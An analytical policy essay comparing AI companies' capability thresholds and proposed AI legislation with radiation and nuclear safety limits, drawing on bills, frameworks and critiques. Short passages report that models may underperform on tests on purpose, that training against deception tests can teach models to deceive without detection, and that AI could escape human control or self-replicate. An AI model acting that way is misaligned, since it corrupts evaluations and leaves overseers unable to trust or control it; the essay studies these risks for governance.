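Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, but American bills have mostly not set numerical ones. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill dated July 22, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster as severe as those in SB 53. The bill uses the word "material" instead of a probability, and the probabilities that a developer and a regulator take it to mean could differ by a factor of a thousand.

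Another bill would have companies set their own risk thresholds. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and comply with frameworks that include risk thresholds for catastrophe. This would make companies' assumptions visible, which is an improvement on "material", but two companies could publish very different thresholds and both obey the law.

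*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI oversight. The need to define harms and acceptable risks comes first, ahead of the lack of legal powers to inspect and stop models.

### A public hazard scale

An unsigned American policy outline, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a single scale for every developer. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, using the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels for laboratories as models. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop them with the national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The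 agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard. They would have full access to models and facilities during development, but no say over content moderation or business decisions. For AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, contractors would also have to disclose known risks, and could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid serious ones.

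A common scale would make models easier to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each use their own levels, so the labels don't show which company's model is more dangerous. Government agencies have classified knowledge of potential attackers, which a developer's risk model usually lacks.

The outline leaves the hardest choices to the agencies. It does not specify how many levels there would be, what test results would put a model in each, or how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards. It also does not say whether an examiner who found weak safeguards could stop a release. It describes civil liability only for defence AI, so the consequences for a company selling an unsafe model to the public are unclear.

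Six months is probably too short to settle all this. Anthropic, which also borrowed from biosafety levels, gave up its promise to define each level in advance because AI capabilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels. An agency could still draw the lines, since a somewhat arbitrary level that applies to everyone may be better than a different one for each company. But it would also need reliable tests to place models on the scale.

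In its June comments on the first part of OpenAI's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that there were no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical or biological capability, let alone loss of control. Under the blueprint, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was to measure. The institute worried most that Congress could override state AI laws quickly, while the tests and qualified assessors would take years, and that neither the old rules nor the new ones would work in the meantime. The same could happen with a hazard scale if Congress replaced state laws before the agencies had finished the scale.

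### Government testing before release

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Developers would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most serious risks. Outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. Governments would also set standards for safety and robustness, building on methods the industry already uses.

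Microsoft wants compulsory tests only for "frontier-defining" models, because their abilities may be new and governments have sensitive information useful for testing them. A law would have to define that term, perhaps by training compute, though several leading Claude models of 2026 would fall below the American compute threshold. A definition based on capability would need an earlier test to decide which models the government should test.

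Microsoft is less definite about what should happen when a model does badly. It raises the possibility of legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but in its summary it calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put them off-limits. If a test were compulsory but had no failing mark, officials would get information that companies now share only by choice, but companies would not know in advance what they must not build.

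Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for compulsory tests six months earlier. He wanted them to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's later draft bill would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Having one agency decide would prevent conflicting orders to developers, but nobody else could act if that agency were slow or under political pressure.

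Government testers would also need money. The GAAIA draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and independent verifiers. Anthropic spent about as much as that annual $100 million on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model takes far less computation than building one. But CAISI would also have to compete with AI companies for specialists, and the draft would let it pay them above the normal government scale.

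### Measuring the pace of development

Other proposals would limit how fast AI improves as well as what a single model may do. In his November essay, Amodei outlines legislation based on five principles. It would cover speed limits on AI that improves itself, independent evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees, risk assessments, tests and audits, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has already started working with some evaluators voluntarily, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

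He calls the proposal "an early outline". A legal speed limit would need an agreed measure of progress, a normal rate to compare it with, and someone with the power to order a slowdown. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. If the law allowed no more than twice the normal pace, Anthropic could be within the limit on one analysis and over it on another.

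In the second part of its blueprint, OpenAI says that pacing should combine collective action by the leading companies with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. It promised concrete proposals "soon". Shared thresholds would ease the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it withdrew its promise to pause. Companies that all stop at the same threshold keep their relative positions, provided they can check that the others have stopped.

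Compute would be the easiest measure to share, but it has become a poorer guide. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* considers measures of capability instead. Benchmark scores are limited as a measure because the most capable models soon score near the maximum, as they did on OpenAI's and Google's hacking puzzles.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, has no such ceiling in practice. Suppose a model reads a four-word passage and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

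(2 × 4 × 8 × 4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and small improvements show up clearly when the text is long. An independent body could keep a collection of new, unpublished text and run every company's model on it. It would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

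Perplexity has no direct connection to danger. Two models could predict text equally well while only one could break into computers, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve such skills without making a model better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of the progress that worries safety researchers. Perplexity would be more useful for tracking the general pace of training, alongside tests of specific dangerous abilities.

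### Emergency plans built around capability thresholds

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes building capability thresholds into China's existing national emergency system. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, the government added AI security to a list of areas for mass monitoring and prevention that also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases.

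Under the proposal, regulators would require each leading developer to publish a safety framework before any emergency. The developer would then run its tests at set intervals to provide early warning. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with disasters that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, for instance through a weapon of mass destruction or an AI that escaped human control.

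Some elements of these proposals already exist in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues, while crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Because a good textbook also lowers barriers, applying this red line takes as much judgement as applying the American companies' thresholds.

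Official guidance is more detailed about incidents than about capabilities. Emergency guidelines for generative AI from TC260, a government standards committee, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, has an appendix on grading AI risks and warns that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. The non-binding 2025 version graded risks by where people use a system, on what scale, and how intelligent it is.

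Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The proposal covers only part of the first two phases of the emergency system, so developers could use a threshold to determine which safeguards to add, but officials would need more than the threshold to decide what to do if a dangerous model had already escaped or a thief had copied it.

The early warning would also depend on developers sharing their results. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published what it found. The European code of practice goes further by requiring developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier they have defined, which gives officials time to plan.

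## Where radiation and AI thresholds agree and differ

The table compares the cases using the six questions applied earlier to the radon level. It covers the thresholds now in force, plus Norway's limit for reindeer meat, which ended in 2025. The last two columns also give the speed of the response and the direction of later changes.

| Threshold | What the test measures, and who measures | What it rests on | What must follow | What did follow, and how soon | Who may change it, and which way it has moved |
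|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US worker dose limit | Dose; the plant | An accepted risk of death | Doses stay below 50 mSv a year, by law | Doses rarely come near the limit | NRC; same number since 1991, looser exceptions proposed |
| US emergency action levels | Plant readings and projected dose; the crew | Evacuation guides and accident studies | Declaration within 15 minutes | NEI gives no count of late declarations | The plant, with NRC approval if the plan gets weaker; fewer levels in the lowest class |
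| Norway's reindeer limit | Caesium in meat; inspectors | Nordic consultations, then diet and livelihoods | No sale | Ban within months in 1986 | Government; up tenfold, halved, then abolished |
| Japan's emergency worker limit | Dose; the plant's owner | ICRP advice and evidence on acute illness | Doses stay below the limit, by law | Six workers exceeded even the raised limit | Health ministry; up, down, then up again for future accidents |
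| Anthropic, biological weapons | Help to attackers; Anthropic | Company judgement | Misuse filters and protection of weights | Safeguards at release, but no filters for contractors for 11 months | Anthropic's board; fewer kinds of weapon, weaker plans for the expert level |
| Anthropic, AI research | Pace of AI progress; Anthropic, checked by METR | A doubling of the normal pace | Security research, logging and published assessments | Declared met in November 2026, with no halt | Anthropic's board; higher threshold, no promise to halt |
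| OpenAI, Critical hacking ability | Hacking tests; OpenAI and outside testers | Company judgement | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Partial pause within a day, release 27 days later | OpenAI; wording unchanged, revision promised |
| Google's alert thresholds | Puzzles and expert trials; Google | Expected progress between tests | Closer study and a response plan | Hacking alert in spring 2025, safeguards by August | Google; numbers removed from the critical levels |
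| Training compute, EU and US states | Operations; the developer | Size of the leading models | Paperwork, risk management and incident reports | California still settling details after ten months | European Commission or legislatures; same numbers |

A reactor crew has 15 minutes to respond, while Google took months to finish its safeguards. Much of that difference is reasonable, because a damaged core gets worse by the hour and a developer can usually hold a model back. But the crew also knows in advance which actions an emergency declaration will trigger, whereas OpenAI still had to work out what its safeguards needed to achieve.

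### Measuring a capability without a dosimeter

A dosimeter is an instrument that records how much radiation a worker receives. Two calibrated dosimeters worn by the same person should give nearly the same reading, whoever made them. AI has no such instrument, and the result of a capability test depends on which tasks the testers choose, how many attempts they allow and how hard they try to get the model's best work.

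Companies also differ in how much effort they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve developers on how well they justify their methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. OpenAI scored 90%, and five companies scored zero.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) points out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since even a determined tester can miss something. For example, users later found that asking models to reason step by step brought out abilities that people thought the models lacked. A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. A dosimeter can be faulty, but the radiation it measures cannot deliberately distort the reading.

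*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes British government guidance that asks for thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". Dose limits easily meet that standard, but most capability thresholds don't. Pistillo cites the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Even METR's own estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up fell on both sides of the company's threshold.

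Arguably, AI capability thresholds should be compared with emergency action levels rather than dose limits. Emergency action levels also depend on indirect signs, such as water levels and power failures, and each emergency class leaves room for the emergency director's judgement. A test of an AI model's hacking ability, like a pressure reading, can give warning of harm without measuring it.

Emergency action levels resemble AI thresholds more closely than dose limits do, but the signs they rely on are much better understood. Engineers know how a loss of cooling damages fuel and which barriers stand between the fuel and the public. Nobody can say with similar confidence how a score on hacking puzzles translates into successful attacks. Nuclear plant staff also use judgement for cases missing from a long list of specific conditions, whereas in most AI frameworks somebody has to judge whether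 a model has crossed the threshold at all.

Pistillo's proposed remedy would make AI thresholds more like a plant's list. Standards bodies would define "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that make up a dangerous one, and every developer would use the same definitions. The Frontier Model Forum could first seek agreement among its members. Shared definitions would make results easier to compare, but Collman and colleagues doubt that any such list can be complete. In their example, a model could help create a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill at planning and delegating. A model that lacked one of these might still be dangerous because of another.

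### Changing a threshold when it becomes inconvenient

Critics of self-regulation expect a company to rewrite its threshold once complying becomes a burden. The record of xAI, which develops the Grok models, fits that expectation. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework that left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. However, the draft was meant for future models that xAI was not yet developing, so the company did not clearly break a promise.

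Radiation authorities have also changed their numbers under pressure. The next table compares some of those changes with changes by AI companies.

| Change | Who approved it | Published reason | Added in exchange | Return to the old standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's reindeer limit, 1986 | Health and agriculture authorities | Herders' survival and low consumption | Diet advice, clean feeding and body measurements | Halfway, in 1994 |
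| Japan's emergency worker limit, 2011 | Health ministry and radiation council | ICRP advice and no clear acute illness | From November, 250 mSv only for urgent jobs | Yes, after nine months, until 2016 |
| US emergency action levels, 2024 | NRC, on the industry's draft | A reason for each change | Some levels that crews can assess faster | No |
| Anthropic's security standard, 2025 | Anthropic's board | Jailbreaks matter more than theft | Nothing | No |
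| Google's critical levels, 2025 | Google | Focus on the most severe threats | A threshold for manipulation | No |
| Anthropic's promise to halt, 2026 | Anthropic's board | A collective-action problem | Risk Reports, a roadmap and some outside review | No |

Radiation and AI thresholds differ in who sets them and how much notice the public gets. The Norwegian authorities did not own the reindeer they regulated, nor did the Japanese authorities own the reactors. The American nuclear industry writes its own guide to emergency levels, but the NRC has to endorse it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its threshold policy propose changes to that policy, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, whereas the NRC gave the public 45 days to comment on its 2026 radiation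 proposal.

Approval by a public authority does not guarantee a careful decision. Japan raised its radiation limit for workers within three days of the earthquake, partly by e-mail. The NRC's current revision follows a presidential order to expand nuclear power. Still, outsiders can challenge an American agency through formal comments and in Congress, but they have no comparable way to challenge a company's board.

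Anthropic is better than most developers at publishing its reasons. In its changelog, for example, it explains that it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six because the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve the tests. In 2024 it also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive independently, explaining that the abilities it had originally specified did not warrant those safeguards.

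The changelog omits at least one change, though. Anthropic's first policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that a later version had dropped this promise, which no other framework they reviewed contained. The change matters because a company that has not budgeted for a pause will find one harder to accept.

Google removed other details in its September 2025 revision. According to Stelling and colleagues, it dropped the names of all three councils that could review its safety decisions under the earlier framework. Google also removed a list of the evidence it would collect after release to check its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and note that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the changes reflect what Google has learned or weaken the framework.

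When an authority loosens a limit, the measures it adds in exchange can matter as much as the new number. Norway raised its legal limit tenfold, but its measures prevented most of the dose that herders would have received from food. Anthropic mainly added information. Its roadmap goals are not binding, but it says it will strive not to lower them "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Information does not protect anyone directly, but it allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's account of its own progress.

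Some revisions to AI frameworks have made them stricter. An early essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, observed that Google's framework did not yet commit the company to any safeguards. The current version commits Google to safeguards for models at a critical level.

Changes to a radiation limit are also easier to see. When the limit rose from 600 to 6,000 Bq/kg and later fell to 3,000, anyone could tell that it had increased tenfold and then halved. When Google changed its threshold from a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks to added harm "at severe scale", nobody outside the company could work out how far the threshold had moved.

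The critics' claim is too broad, because governments also changed their radiation limits even when those limits did not bind them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both declared thresholds crossed when doing so was burdensome or embarrassing, although Anthropic did so only after removing its promise to halt. Company thresholds are easier to weaken because no outsider has to approve the change and there is no fixed scale for measuring its size.

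### Whether the frameworks are too vague

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, tested the complaint about vagueness systematically. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% for a practice the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

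The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, under the policy it has since replaced, and OpenAI followed with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring practices on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area, each a quarter of the total | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
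| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance is the area where AI developers could improve most by copying one another. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a risk committee and promises yearly outside audits. OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse a safety decision, and Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously. Any developer could adopt all of these measures without new research.

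Companies will find it harder to improve how they set thresholds by copying each other, because none of them does it well. No framework states an acceptable risk as both a probability and a severity. None scores above 10% on measurable standards for misuse safeguards, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. Ten of the twelve companies also pay little or no attention to changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

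Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They scored companies' written promises rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They also scored whether a threshold existed, not whether it was low enough. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Companies outside the five leading developers earned 16 of the 65 best scores, and these companies may find it easier to make promises they are unlikely to have to keep.

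A vague threshold can still affect what a company does. OpenAI never defined how many systems counted as "many", but it still paused work on Astra. Radiation rules also contain vague terms, such as "reasonable assurance" and "reasonably achievable". The NRC can tell a plant what those terms require, whereas an AI company usually interprets its own terms.

Legislation only partly changes this. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework that says only what the developer "may" do leaves little to violate, so the fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague unless the state also requires specific content.

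### The comparison with nuclear risk management

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, has published two essays that compare AI developers with older industries. Both give their authors' views, not the institute's. Collman and colleagues write that running a nuclear plant legally requires such deep understanding and so many backup measures that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. AI frameworks mostly address dangers that somebody has already thought of.

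Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate its total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the chance that its tests miss a dangerous ability. They also want each developer to state how much residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) it will accept. They found no process for producing these numbers in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

The second essay, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), is by a former ExxonMobil engineer. It puts the highest single risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew on a mission. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million.

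AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 to 10% for human extinction from AI. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer concedes that the comparison is rough because the survey covers a whole field rather than one project in one year and leaves out AI's benefits. Spread evenly over 50 years, a 5% risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, still more than 300 times Compton's limit.

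One objection is that the AI numbers are too unreliable to use this way. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of failed pumps and valves, while the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues, who favour stating risk thresholds, also advise against letting such estimates determine release decisions. Collman and colleagues answer that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but not to treat them as precise.

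Defenders of the companies can also point to the nuclear industry's history. American dose limits before 1991 were not based on a calculation of risk, and the NRC required a standard scheme of emergency levels only after Three Mile Island. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Collman and colleagues reply that people could accept learning from car crashes because no crash could end civilisation. This reply is persuasive for loss of control over a very capable AI, but weaker for most cyberattacks, because they do limited damage and defenders can learn from them.

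Anthropic has since met part of the demand, because its Risk Reports assess the risk that remains after safeguards. But they describe that risk in words such as "low", which two readers could take to mean very different probabilities. MIRI's engineer knew of no major developer that had published a concrete estimate.

### Where the analogy fails

Radiation harms the person who receives the dose, but a dangerous capability harms nobody until someone uses it or the model misbehaves. Exceeding a dose limit is therefore a violation in itself, while a developer may release a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. A capable model is more like reactor fuel than a dose, because the fuel does not endanger people nearby as long as the barriers around it hold.

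Unlike reactor fuel, an AI model can learn from the tests used to inspect it. Engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. The MIRI engineer warns that training a model to pass a test for deception can also teach it to deceive without being caught. This would turn an evident failure into a hidden one and make the improved test result misleading.

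The damage from a failed barrier is also easier to reduce for radiation than for AI. After a radioactive release, people can leave, workers can remove soil, and some of the contamination decays within years. Norwegian herders could bring a reindeer's contamination back below the limit by feeding it clean fodder. No comparable remedy exists for a model that has spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that very little can prevent wide use of a model once its developer has released it openly, and that further training can cheaply remove its safeguards.

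A thief with a copy of a model's weights could do the same. Copies can become more dangerous as people build better tools around them. Defenders can reduce some of the danger by fixing the software flaws that a model might exploit, but they have no equally quick remedy for a biological weapon. The developer cannot recall the copies, so any safeguards it strengthens after the model has spread apply only to the versions it still controls.
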